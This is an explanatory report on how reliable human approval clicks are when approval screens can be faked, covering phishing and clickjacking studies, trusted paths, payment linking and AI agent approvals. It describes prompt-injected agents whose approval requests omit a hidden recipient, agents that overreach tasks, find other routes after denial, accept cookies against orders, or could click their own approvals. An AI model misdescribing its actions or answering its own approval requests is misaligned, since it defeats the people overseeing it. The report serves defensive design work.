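# How reliable human approval is when the approval screen can be faked

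## What an approval click is supposed to prove

In an approval request, a system pauses to ask a person to allow or refuse one stated action. Banks ask before a transfer, phones before an app uses the microphone, and websites before they store tracking files on a visitor's computer. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can send email, edit files and spend money for their users, ask before steps with consequences. The requester is the program, website, company or agent seeking approval. The approver is whoever answers, usually a person but sometimes an automated reviewer. Once the approver clicks "approve", the system goes ahead as if a person had agreed to what happens next.

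A user can click "approve" without having agreed to what the agent will do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) illustrates this with an email. A user asks an agent to send a weekly report to their manager, but an attacker has taken control of the agent, and it prepares a message that also blind-copies an address the attacker owns. The agent's approval request correctly gives the file, the subject line and the manager's address but leaves out the blind copy. The request matches the task the user set, so they approve it.

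That sentence is narration, the requester's own description of the action it wants allowed. Kodathala and colleagues showed it to 15 language models acting as automated approvers, and all 15 approved. They then showed the same models a card that separate software had built from the email itself, with both recipients in the title, and all 15 refused. The email was the same both times. The result doesn't show how often people would approve, but a person who sees only the narration has no more information than the models had when they approved.

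### Six conditions

A click is evidence that someone agreed to an action only if six conditions are met, and the email can fail to meet any of them.

1. The screen is genuine. Spoofing means making an approval screen show something other than what the answer will authorise, as the agent does when it omits the blind copy. It also means imitating a genuine screen, as a web page could by drawing a lookalike of the mail program's approval window.

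2. The click is the person's own and lands where they aimed it. An approval typed into a chat can come from anyone who writes in that chat. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study by Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both confirmations came from the person requesting the reset, who did not own the system. A real click can also go astray: clickjacking is the arrangement of a display so that a person's click lands on a control they did not mean to press.

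3. The action that runs is the one on the screen. The user might approve a message to the manager alone, and the agent might add the copy afterwards. An approval that names a session or a tool, and not one exact message, leaves room for this.

4. The person looked. Both addresses may stand on the screen in plain type and go unread. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study warns against reading a run of approvals as growing trust, since habit or fatigue would produce the same run.

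5. The person could judge it. An unfamiliar address might belong to an attacker or to the manager's assistant, and the user may have no way to tell. Privacy policies are an everyday case of the same trouble. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) describe agreement to them as a single click at the end of a long, opaque document, and take up a proposal from legal scholars that whoever designs the click should have to produce evidence that people understood the terms that matter.

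6. Refusing was a real option. If the only way to get the report out before a deadline is to accept the extra recipient, the click mostly records the deadline. Refusal also has to have some effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for another path after a user denies them permission, so a user may say no and find the same thing done by a different route.

Older thinking about consent covers part of this list. Thomson and Caceres, writing about permission prompts on the web, borrow three requirements from the Belmont Report, a text on the ethics of medical research: information, comprehension and voluntariness. These roughly correspond to an accurate screen, a person able to judge it and a real chance to refuse. But a patient signing a form in a clinic seldom has to worry that the form is forged or that someone will later attach the signature to a different operation,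 while both worries are ordinary on a computer.

### Why one failure is enough

A click is evidence of agreement only if the person would have acted differently had they disagreed. In the email case, users see the same sentence and press the same button whether they are happy to copy in the second address or would be appalled by it, so the click is not evidence that they agreed to it.

The strength of a click as evidence is the rate at which approvers allow requests they would want, divided by the rate at which they allow requests they would not want. A ratio of 1 means that the click adds nothing to what was already known. If any one condition fails completely, the ratio becomes 1 however well the others hold, so an attacker needs to defeat only one. An expert who reads every word, with unlimited time and complete freedom to refuse, is still reading the wrong words if the screen is false.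 A perfectly accurate screen doesn't help if the agent pressed the button itself.

European data protection law has the same structure. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a guide from the board of EU data protection regulators, states that consent is invalid unless it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Organisations must also show that people can refuse or withdraw consent without suffering for it.

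Reviewers' attention, judgement and freedom to refuse usually fail only partly, so the ratio of harmless to unsafe approval rates falls towards 1 without reaching it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers approved 91.7% of the harmless requests and 55.0% of the unsafe ones, a ratio of about 1.7. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, approval at those rates would lower the unsafe share from ten in every thousand requests to about six in every thousand approved, a much smaller reduction than someone reading "approved" in a log might expect.

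### Who can shape the screen

An outside attacker has to interfere with an approval screen that someone else owns. *Clickjacking*, by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, traces the attack of that name to a sensitive control shown out of context, such as a site's button that the attacker has made transparent, so that the person acts out of context too. With agents the interference can be less direct. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The only button on the web page is labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to a criminal's account. A confirmation message that copies the label then shows the user a request to approve "Save draft". The agent has not been hijacked, but it has passed on the page's false label.

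A business that controls its own approval screen can get a click that doesn't prove consent without forging anything. Planet49, a German company that ran online promotional games, showed entrants a pre-ticked box consenting to advertising cookies, which they had to untick to refuse. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a box does not produce valid consent, and that pressing the button to enter a lottery does not show consent to cookies either (*Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent*, 2019). The click on that button was genuine, but it was good evidence only that someone wanted to enter the lottery.

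The agent itself may also be working for somebody else because of prompt injection, which is text planted in what an AI agent reads in order to redirect it, such as a line in an incoming email that the model takes for an instruction. OWASP (2025), which publishes security guidance for software developers, put the hijacking of agents' behaviour among the main threats in its top ten for such systems. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) adds poisoned tools and compromised models as other ways to subvert an agent.

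An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that agents did more than they were asked to do, while staying within the permissions they had been given. This is evidence of overreach, but not of agents deceiving their approvers for their own ends. Overreach still matters for approval because an agent that has expanded a task may well describe the expanded version as what the user asked for.

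The agent case differs because the party under oversight often writes the question. Weng compares it with a hardware wallet, a small device on which people confirm cryptocurrency payments. With a wallet, the software on the computer is suspect, but a separate secure chip supplies the payment details to the screen. In many coding agents, the suspect component itself writes the summary that the human reads, or in Weng's phrase, "the renderer is the adversary". The agent also has advantages that a clickjacker or a cookie banner lacks. It has the user's original instruction and can word its request to match. It chooses when to ask, and Kodathala and colleagues assume in their threat model that it can ask again after a refusal, send a flood of requests, or split one large action into several that each look minor.

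### How approval requests came to be everywhere

Engineers dealt with forged screens before the web existed. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) required the more secure classes of computer to provide a trusted path, a channel between a person and trusted code in which no other program can display anything, read input or respond. In class B2, the path protected logging in, and only the user could open it. Class B3 extended it to other sensitive operations and required it to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

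Warnings and permission dialogs later put security questions to people with no security training. By the early 2010s, according to the research that Hossain and colleagues review, few users paid attention to the permission screens that appeared when they installed an app. *Six-day antedating of "clickjacking"* (Hugo, 2016) traces the word to a conference talk title of 12 September 2008 by the researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman. Within days they had withdrawn the talk so that the software company Adobe could prepare a patch (Dark Reading, *Disclosure of Major New Web Clickjacking Threat Gets Deferred*, 2008). Grossman also relayed a report that browser makers had known of the technique since 2002 (CGISecurity, *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack*, 2008). European privacy rules led to cookie banners and to cases like Planet49. More recently, Wang, Li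 and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found runtime approval in 15 of 21 production AI agent systems. In a coding agent, they write, one task such as reorganising a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change, shell command or call to another service.

### Truthful display and good judgement

The military criteria dealt with whether a person was really talking to the trusted system, but they could not ensure that the person would then decide well. The six conditions divide the same way. Some are properties of machines, which engineers can build and test: a genuine screen, a click that lands where the person aimed it, and a match between the screen and the action that runs. However, software cannot decode every action. Weng gives the example of a compiled program that the checking software cannot read, and has the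 display mark such an action as uninspectable instead of passing it as safe.

Displaying an action accurately does not ensure that the approver looks at it, understands it and feels able to refuse. Design can help with all three but can't guarantee any of them. Weng states that the mechanism secures a faithful presentation and that comprehension is out of scope. Kodathala and colleagues likewise accept that a person can approve a harmful action even when the screen displays it truthfully.

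Hossain and colleagues show how easily this happens. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is accurate, but the action is forbidden because the file's contents were copied from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

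In one experiment, adding the exact details of the action to the conventional prompt cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps cut them to 32.5%, and a screen that also used those steps to state the action's consequence cut them to 24.2%. Approvals of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. The study was small, with 20 unpaid volunteers for each screen, and the gap between the two best designs could be due to chance. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because half the requests were unsafe. Most people see far fewer unsafe requests at work, and long runs of harmless ones give them less reason to be suspicious. Even so, volunteers who had accurate information and a clear statement of the consequence approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

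## Checking that the screen is real and the click lands where it was aimed

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had no reason to doubt that the approval screen was genuine. Outside an experiment, people have to judge whether the screen is real, usually from its appearance alone. They also have to trust that the button under the pointer is the one they think it is.

### Why a dialog is easy to copy

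Any program that controls part of the screen can draw an exact copy of an operating system's dialog box there. A web page controls most of the browser window, and it doesn't need a security flaw to draw the copy, because web pages normally draw text, boxes and buttons. People are also used to seeing such boxes appear over whatever else is on the screen, because operating systems display their own requests that way.

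Pressing "approve" on a fake approval screen authorises nothing by itself, because the click never reaches the system that holds the permission. An attacker uses the fake screen to collect something the real system will accept, typically a password or PIN. Several studies of fake screens therefore count the passwords people type.

### Whether people notice

People miss fakes even when they are looking for them. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university staff and students 19 websites, 12 of them fake, and asked which were fraudulent. The average participant got 11.6 right, not far above chance. The most successful fake copied the Bank of the West home page at an address with two v's in place of the w, and 20 of the 22 participants accepted it. Of the two who rejected it, one spotted the double v and the other noticed an old date on the page.

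Another fake included a drawing of the browser's own address bar and padlock, and 81% of participants thought it was the real PayPal site. 77% also thought a genuine page from the broker E*Trade was fake; it had a plain design and an unfamiliar address. The five participants who judged sites only by what was on the page, and never looked at the browser's own controls, got the five lowest scores.

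A page can also draw an entire browser window inside itself. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, had 27 people classify 12 websites and found this trick as effective as a lookalike address. Reading a help file about the browser's security features made participants more likely to accept both real and fake sites. Criminals have since adopted the trick, according to *Browser-in-the-browser attacks*, by the security company Kaspersky. A shopping site offers a "sign in with" button, and the sign-in window that appears is a drawing that includes the correct address. Kaspersky warns that close inspection won't expose the fake. Trying to drag the window off the page will, because the drawing can't leave the page that contains it.

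In ordinary life people aren't looking for fakes. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to do routine tasks on its website, with a stronger hint of trouble at each login. They first removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, and all 63 customers whose behaviour they could confirm still typed their passwords. Next they removed the personal picture that the bank shows each customer to prove the site is genuine, and 58 of 60 carried on. Finally they replaced the login page with a full-page security warning, and 30 of 57 clicked through it.

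Some of these customers played a role with a made-up account, and they took more risks than those who used their own accounts. Among customers using their own accounts, 23 of 25 logged in without the picture and 8 of 22 went past the warning. The study may also have missed the most careful customers, because three people refused to sign the consent form over worries about their banking data.

Others have disputed how widely the result applies. Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* (2014), relay the criticism that the participants were mostly students who may have felt obliged to finish the researcher's tasks. They also describe an experiment by Herzberg and Margulies in which about 60% of users detected a fake login page. Those users were taking computer science courses and could earn bonus marks for catching attacks, and the researchers excluded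 the 26% who made no effort to catch them. In Lee and Bauer's own test, 482 people used an imitation bank over several days, and 73% logged in when the security image disappeared. That figure probably comes closest to everyday banking, although the accounts held only what participants were earning from the study.

Dialogs from the operating system do somewhat better, but many people still fall for imitations. In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012) paid 504 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to review three online games. The third site, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed a notice that the game needed software from Microsoft or Apple, followed by an imitation of the window in which the computer asks for its owner's password. Of the 504 people, 95 (19%) typed a password that they later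 admitted was real. When the researchers repeated one of the most effective versions, 41 of 199 people (21%) did the same.

The copies had mistakes. The Windows version showed "Username" where the real one shows "User name", and the Mac version wasn't centred on the screen. A more careful attacker might make better copies.

Many of the participants who did not enter their passwords had not recognized the trick. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 356 of them why, and 173 (48.6%) said they thought the window was an attempt to steal the password. More (209) said they were worried about the software. One participant did not know the administrator's password and added, "If I had known the password, I probably would have entered it".

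One Mac user checked whether a password box was real by using the feature that spreads out every open window. The box appeared as part of the browser's window, not as a separate window. The test worked because a web page can't control that view.

### What each remedy depends on

A reliable check that a screen is real needs something that other programs can't reproduce. The US military criteria of 1985 required a trusted path for this purpose. Designers have built trusted paths in several ways, nearly all of which require the user to do something.

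Windows has a **reserved key sequence**, Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which the operating system catches before any other program can and responds to with its own screen. Someone who presses those keys before typing a password is typing it into the operating system's screen, as long as the system itself hasn't been compromised. But people may forget to press them when a convincing password box is already on display. According to Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, Windows doesn't explicitly tell people to withhold their passwords until they have pressed the keys, and legitimate programs often ask for passwords without them. They also cite a field study by Libonati and colleagues of such sequences for web logins. No mechanism in the study came close to being foolproof, even though participants knew that the researchers were testing them and had incentives to protect their passwords.

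Windows can also show a request on a separate secure desktop, where ordinary programs can't draw. An administrator can require this for Windows passwords with the policy *Require trusted path for credential entry*. Without this policy, people type those passwords in their normal session, where malicious code may be able to read them. The secure desktop protects a genuine request from interference, but it can't stop a web page from drawing a fake one on the ordinary desktop, so the person has to notice that the desktop never switched.

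Windows dims the rest of the screen as a cue that a prompt is genuine. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues left the dimming out of their imitation prompts and still collected real passwords from 57 of the 192 people assigned to them, so the researchers doubt that dimming helps much.

**Areas that only the browser can draw.** The address bar and padlock sit outside the page, where a website can't draw. *Trusted Paths for Browsers* explains that a hostile site that can fake these signals doesn't need to break the encryption behind them. Users must therefore know where the page ends and the browser begins, which some designs make harder. *The Line of Death* (2017) describes a Windows browsing mode that hid its controls until the user made a particular gesture. A tester built an imitation of PayPal that intercepted the gesture and displayed false controls. The problem is worse on phones, where space is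 so limited that there are "no trustworthy pixels", and any app can imitate another app or the phone's own system.

A bank or an operating system can display a picture that the person chose during setup and that an impostor shouldn't know. This works if people recognise the picture, notice when it is missing, and understand what its absence means. When Schechter's team replaced the picture with a notice saying that the bank was upgrading the feature, nearly all participants typed their passwords anyway. A fake site can also fetch the picture from the real bank and show it. Banks nonetheless told customers that seeing the picture meant it was safe to type the password, and one participant said he ignored the browser's warning because the picture was there.

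Lee and Bauer got mixed results when they made the picture harder to overlook. A blinking picture made people less likely to log in when the picture was missing, but features such as requiring a click on the picture at every login did not necessarily help.

Dedicated hardware, such as a payment terminal, has its own screen and keypad, so nothing else can draw on the screen. This option requires the least of the person but costs the most, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues consider it impractical for general use. They add that using a phone instead means relying on another general-purpose computer, which may have the same weakness.

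With all of these remedies except dedicated hardware, an attacker who can't copy the sign can leave it out, and the defence then depends on the user noticing that it is missing. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest combining mechanisms, so that the user presses the reserved keys and then expects to see the picture. They conclude more firmly that operating systems should forbid collecting login passwords in any other way, because every legitimate exception trains people to respond to fake prompts.

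That conclusion applies to approval steps in general. If a company normally takes approvals in one protected window but sometimes accepts them by email link, its staff have no reason to find an emailed request odd. An AI agent should not be able to raise an approval request inside its own chat window, because it writes most of what appears there and could produce a perfect copy of a genuine request. These precautions don't help when a genuine dialog contains false text, because the dialog passes every test of authenticity.

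### How clickjacking works

In clickjacking, the button is real and the click reaches the system that holds the permission. The attacker deceives the person by manipulating what they see around the button or when they see it. Huang and colleagues classify these attacks by what the attacker falsifies.

A genuine approval screen may be the target of an attack. Websites can embed pieces of one another, as when a news page carries a Facebook "Like" button, and the outer page partly controls how the embedded piece appears. An attacker's page could cover the recipient and the amount in an embedded payment form but leave the genuine "Pay" button showing.

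A page may display a false pointer some distance from the real one, which is hidden. The person moves the false pointer to a link that skips an advertisement and clicks, but the click lands under the real pointer, on a button that turns on their webcam.

An attack may also exploit timing. People take a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen. If a sensitive button replaces a harmless one just before a person clicks, the click goes through before they notice the change.

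The website receives an ordinary click from a logged-in user, so its records look the same as for a real approval. By 2012, criminals and pranksters had widely used the version of the attack that hides the click's target to spread links through Twitter and Facebook. Huang and colleagues knew of no timing attack outside the laboratory.

### What the clickjacking experiments measured

Huang and colleagues recruited 3,521 people on Mechanical Turk for a short paid task. They excluded repeat participants and, where the test required a Facebook login, anyone whose login they couldn't confirm. This left 2,064 people, each of whom was shown one simulated attack or a control, in some cases with a defence in place. The three attacks succeeded 43%, 47% and 98% of the time against users without a defence.

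The researchers' own defence, InContext, has websites mark which of their buttons are sensitive. Before delivering a click to such a button, the browser compares a screenshot of that part of the screen with an image of the button drawn on its own, and cancels the click if the two differ. Further rules cover the pointer and timing. The researchers built the screenshot comparison into a version of Internet Explorer 9, where it added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click. They only simulated the pointer protections for the experiment.

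| Attack | Condition | Clicked the target |
|---|---|---|
| False pointer, webcam button | Button present, no attack | 4 of 68 |
| | No attack, page asks people to press the button | 6 of 73 |
| | Attack, no defence | 31 of 72 |
| | Page may not change the pointer's appearance | 12 of 72 |
| | Surroundings freeze when the real pointer comes within 20 pixels | 3 of 72 |
| Google permission window appears in mid double-click | Attack, no defence | 43 of 90 |
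| | Button inactive for its first quarter-second | 2 of 91 |
| | Button inactive for its first half-second | 1 of 89 |
| | Pointer must enter the window from outside | 0 of 88 |
| "Like" button appears in a fast clicking game (clicks on the pointer's first pass only) | Attack, no defence | 78 of 84 |
| | Freezing with a 20-pixel margin, half-second delay, pointer entry from outside | 12 of 73 |
| | The same, plus a half-second wait after the pointer enters | 3 of 73 |
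| | The same, with both waits at one second | 1 of 71 |

The control groups show that a few people will press a webcam button even when nobody is tricking them, so a defence that leaves 3 of 72 people pressing it is about as effective as any defence could be.

The 98% also has to be compared with the results from two further groups, who played the clicking game with no clickjacking. For them, the sensitive button appeared in plain view as the next thing to click. In one group 83 of 84 people pressed the "Like" button, and in the other 69 of 71 pressed the button that switched on the webcam. The game had taught them to click on whatever appeared, so hiding the button could hardly have raised the share who clicked it.

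InContext can't do much about deliberate clicks. Under the strictest settings, only 1 person in 71 pressed the button on the pointer's first pass, but 45 of the 71 pressed it in the end. The logs recorded many players moving the pointer around the button for several seconds before deciding to click, perhaps to finish the game sooner. Designers of approval screens should probably worry more about those 45 people than about the one, since the defence gave the 45 time to see what they were pressing and no attacker had to falsify anything to get their clicks.

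### Why visible doesn't mean seen

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, later drafted a specification based on InContext. A click would count only if the target had been fully visible for a minimum time, 0.8 seconds by default. In *Clickjacking Revisited* (2014), Akhawe, He and colleagues tested whether attacks could succeed while meeting this requirement. They wrote five small games in which a "Like" button stayed in full view for at least a second before the click, and tried them on 568 people.

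The most effective game worked on 99% of players. It briefly showed a pointer drifting off course, and when players corrected for this, they moved the real pointer onto the button. Another game kept players watching falling blocks in one corner of the screen while they clicked in the opposite corner, where the button had replaced the clicking area without warning (55%). A third taught players to click whenever a moving object flashed red, then made it flash as it passed beneath the button (53%). The other two relied on people overshooting a fast-moving target (29%) and on the difficulty of stopping a well-practised sequence of movements (20%).

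These rates exclude everyone who said in a survey that they had clicked knowingly, which cut the group in the drifting-pointer game from 122 people to 71. The trick worked on about 57% of all 122. The survey is also questionable, because Huang and colleagues had asked the same questions two years earlier and stopped relying on the answers when they contradicted the logs. Akhawe and colleagues don't report a control group that encountered the button without a trick, so we can't tell how many people would have pressed it anyway. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the games show that a button can satisfy every rule in the draft and still go unnoticed by the person who presses it.

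A browser can measure whether and for how long a button was on the screen, but not whether the person looked towards it, recognised it, or decided before their hand moved. Akhawe and colleagues treat these as separate steps of perception and action, and each of their games interferes with at least one. They considered having software analyse several seconds of the whole screen for trickery, but concluded that this would require a model of human vision, including its illusions, which nobody had. Lengthening the delay also has limits, because in the falling-blocks game the pointer rests on the button throughout and so satisfies a rule that makes it wait there.

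### Defences for an approval button

The simplest defence is to prevent a page from being displayed inside any other. The website sends an instruction with the page, and the browser enforces it. A "Like" button can't use this defence because it has to appear in other people's pages, but an approval page seldom needs to.

Even so, Akhawe and colleagues cite surveys from around 2012 in which three of the ten most visited websites and 70% of the top banking sites had no protection against clickjacking. Those figures are too old to describe today's web, but they show how slowly an easy fix can spread. Refusing embedding also doesn't stop every attack. In the double-click experiment, Google's permission page refused embedding, so the attack opened the page in a separate window.

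Visibility checks like InContext's protect pages that have to be embedded in other sites. An earlier check, in the NoScript add-on for Firefox, applied to all content embedded from another site because nothing identified which buttons were sensitive. It raised false alarms and then asked the user to confirm, which added another approval request. Letting websites mark their own sensitive buttons avoids this, but protects only the sites that mark them.

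Making a button inactive for its first quarter of a second on screen cut the double-click attack's successes from 43 of 90 people to 2 of 91. An attacker who knows the length of the delay can show the button that much earlier. Huang and colleagues assumed this in their clicking game, so they added a wait that starts when the pointer reaches the button. Users complain about buttons that don't respond, and Akhawe and colleagues gave this annoyance as the reason Firefox was the only browser to apply such delays consistently as of 2014.

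Chrome relied on a second click for some of its security decisions. Akhawe and colleagues expect only this defence to work against their own games, and only if the second button appears somewhere unpredictable, because otherwise a game could train people to press both. Huang and colleagues also note that a well-timed double-click can get through a confirmation box. Requiring a second click adds effort to every approval. Facebook asked for one only when it already suspected fraud.

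Another approach removes the separate dialog. In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed that an app leave a gap in its screen where the operating system draws a control, such as a camera button. Pressing the button both requests and grants access to the camera. An app gains nothing by drawing an imitation, because clicking it grants no access and reveals no password. The real button still needs protection from clickjacking. According to Huang and colleagues, the original design addressed concealment and timing but overlooked the pointer.

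Many of these defenses were designed for a mouse. On a touch screen nobody can fake the pointer, because it is the user's finger, but the system also loses its best clue to where the user's attention is. It can't freeze the screen as a pointer approaches or require the pointer to come in from outside. Apps on a phone share a display just as web pages do, so one app may be able to cover another's button. Four of the five games work by touch, and Akhawe and colleagues found that only the second click suits both kinds of device equally well.

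For an approval that matters, a designer can combine the simpler measures: a separate page or window that other pages can't embed, a button that stays inactive for half a second, and, for the few actions that justify it, a second confirmation elsewhere on the screen. These would stop most accidental clicks but would do little to protect someone who clicks through whatever comes up.

### Clicks that no person made

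An AI agent that operates a web browser for its user can click the buttons meant to record the user's consent. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with cookie banners. In 24,120 trials, the researchers gave agents running on six language models everyday tasks, such as checking the weather or shopping, on mock websites where a consent box blocked the page.

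With no instruction about privacy, the agents accepted the cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they answered the box. When the researchers told them to deny all cookies, the agents still accepted in 14.4%. Under that order, GPT-4o-mini accepted 46.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 1.8%. All six models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

The design of the box also made a large difference, so the tricks website owners developed to steer people evidently work on agents too. When the box had no decline button, agents without instructions always accepted, and agents told to refuse accepted 46.7% of the time. A banner that spelled out the consequences of accepting lowered the acceptance rate among agents without instructions to 24.6%.

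Saito and colleagues doubt that such a click meets the European requirement that consent be specific and informed. Tracking companies will often still treat it as permission, because the signal they receive looks like any other acceptance. The user may never learn that they were asked for consent.

Accepting cookies is a mild case, but an agent that controls the mouse and keyboard could also approve a request about its own actions if that request appears anywhere the agent can click. A trusted path, by definition, prevents other programs from answering, which matters more now that the program asking for permission can also use the screen. Telling the agent not to press the button is unreliable, judging by how often the agents in this study accepted cookies against orders. The button has to be where the agent can't press it, either on another device or in a part of the system that ignores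 clicks generated by software.

### What a touch on a security key proves

Requiring a physical gesture is one way to prevent an agent from giving the approval itself. A security key is a small device, often shaped like a USB stick, with a sensor that its owner touches. A passkey works similarly, using a secret stored on a phone or laptop that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. In both cases the website sends a fresh random value, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature.

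The device produces signatures only for the web address at which its owner registered it. A lookalike site with two v's in place of a w therefore gets no signature it can use at the real bank. The machine, rather than the user, compares the addresses, a check that nearly all of Dhamija's participants failed.

A touch is good evidence that somebody was at the device at that moment. It doesn't identify them, because a colleague or a child can touch a key left in a laptop. A fingerprint or PIN narrows down who it was. How much any of these checks proves also depends on where the signing secret is stored. If it is in ordinary software on a computer that the agent controls, the agent may be able to produce the signature without anyone touching the device.

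The gesture is weakest as evidence of what the person agreed to. Most security keys have no display, so the owner relies on the computer's screen to learn what the touch is for, and that screen can be faked in the ways described above. A compromised wallet website can exploit this reliance too. Someone expecting a login prompt will touch the key for whichever request arrives, and if that request is a payment, the bank receives a valid signature for it.

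## Showing the real action and tying the approval to it

In that last example, the bank holds a valid signature for a payment its customer never saw. Designers have two measures against this. Trusted rendering means building the approval text from the pending action, using code the requester doesn't control. Binding means tying an approval to one exact action, so it can't authorise any other. Engineers worked on both long before AI agents existed, first for signed documents and then for bank payments.

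### What you see is what you sign

To create a digital signature, software combines a document's bits with a secret key to produce a value that anyone with the matching public key can check. The check fails if even one bit has changed. But Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the signer sees only one possible representation of those bits, which depends on the program that displays the file.

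A signed document can therefore change in appearance while its signature stays valid. Alsaid and Mitchell's *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* discusses files that contain small programs, such as spreadsheet macros, which can alter the displayed text when someone reopens the file. Whoever prepared the document could get a signature on one text and later show another.

"What you see is what you sign" is the requirement that a signer sees exactly what the signature covers. Alsaid and Mitchell describe several ways to meet it, all with drawbacks. Signing only plain text is safe but rules out most documents. A trusted viewer that strips out the active parts has to understand every file format, including proprietary ones that change with each release. A commercial product of the time printed the document to an image file, showed the signer the image and signed that. This worked for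 any format, but the result was bulky and much less flexible than the original.

One proposal is to have the program that created the document also produce a fixed version for signing, which requires that program to be trustworthy. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be trusting the agent to summarize its own action accurately, which is how many approval requests already work.

Lioy and colleagues' definition also covers anyone who reads the document later. What the signer saw must mean the same thing as what any later reader sees, at any time and on any computer. The two needn't look identical, since a poorly printed fax of an order is still an order. In an approval step, the later reader is usually a machine that carries out the action, so the screen must accurately describe what the machine then does.

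### Linking a code to one payment

European law sets specific rules for this in online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" when a payer authenticates a remote payment. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and protect the displayed details against tampering until the payer has used the authentication code. The code must be specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to. Changing either makes it invalid, and the bank can accept it only once. The preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), does not require a particular technology but mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code.

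Many banks have used text messages to show customers the real payment and tie their approval to it. The customer enters a payment on a computer, and the bank texts the details it received, along with a code, to the customer's phone. The customer compares those details with the payment they meant to make and, if they match, types the code into the computer. If malicious software on the computer has replaced the payee's account number, the text message shows the replacement, because the message travels over the phone network, where the software can't reach it.

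The customer still has to spot the wrong number. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested how well this kind of check works. According to a summary in *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010), about 21% of attacks succeeded when half the digits of the account number had changed, and 61% succeeded when only one digit in eight had. The 2010 paper proposed that the phone instead photograph the payment page, read the text and check it against the bank's message. With an iPhone 3GS, 49 of 60 photographs produced usable text.

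A name is easier to recognise than a string of digits. The EU's new payment regulation extends the practice of checking the payee's name against the account number to more kinds of transfer, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The member states' ambassadors approved the agreement on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026).

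Linking belongs to a wider set of checks called strong customer authentication. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank jointly reported that these checks still work against the kinds of fraud that were common when the rules took effect. Fraudsters increasingly manipulate the payer instead. Such manipulation now accounts for more than half of bank transfer fraud by value across the European Economic Area, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). It can succeed even when the bank follows every linking rule. A customer who believes that a caller is from their bank sees the correct amount and the payee the caller told them to expect, enters the code, and sends the money to a criminal.

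### Four conditions for an agent's approval

Weng applies both traditions to coding agents and calls the resulting property consent integrity. It has four conditions:

1. Trusted code outside the agent builds the approval text from the real action and doesn't rely on the agent's narration.
2. The text includes every fact about the action that matters for security, even if the command is written in a form that hides it. Such facts include where the action sends data, whether it runs downloaded code and whether it destroys something permanently.
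3. The person reads and answers the request over a trusted path.
4. No other action can run under that approval.

These conditions are harder to meet for agents than for document signing, partly because the agent requesting approval normally writes the approval text itself. A designer therefore has to give that job to another component. Weng uses a mediator, a separate program that every consequential action must pass through. If the agent's own description is shown, the mediator labels it as untrusted.

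The other difficulty is describing the action in plain words. A payment is easy to read once software has decoded it, because it is just an amount and a payee. A coding agent's action, however, reaches the operating system as a low-level instruction to start a program, open a network connection or write to a file. The command might run a script whose contents matter far more than its name. Someone has to translate these instructions into consequences that a person can weigh, while a compromised agent may be trying to make the translation fail.

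Because no software can explain every command, Weng relaxes the second condition. The mediator must show every relevant fact it can reliably extract and mark whatever it can't classify as uninspectable or high-risk. It must never allow a "silent approval bypass", in which a consequential action goes ahead with neither the relevant fact nor a warning on the screen.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed flaws that let the approval dialogs of shipped coding agents misdescribe what was about to run. According to Weng, the vendors who received the 2025 report considered it outside their threat models.

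### How much a checker can explain

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. It removes padding from a command, undoes encodings, reads any local script the command would run, and tracks which files came from the internet. Ordinary uses of tools on its trusted list need no approval. If the prototype can't positively clear a command, it prompts the user.

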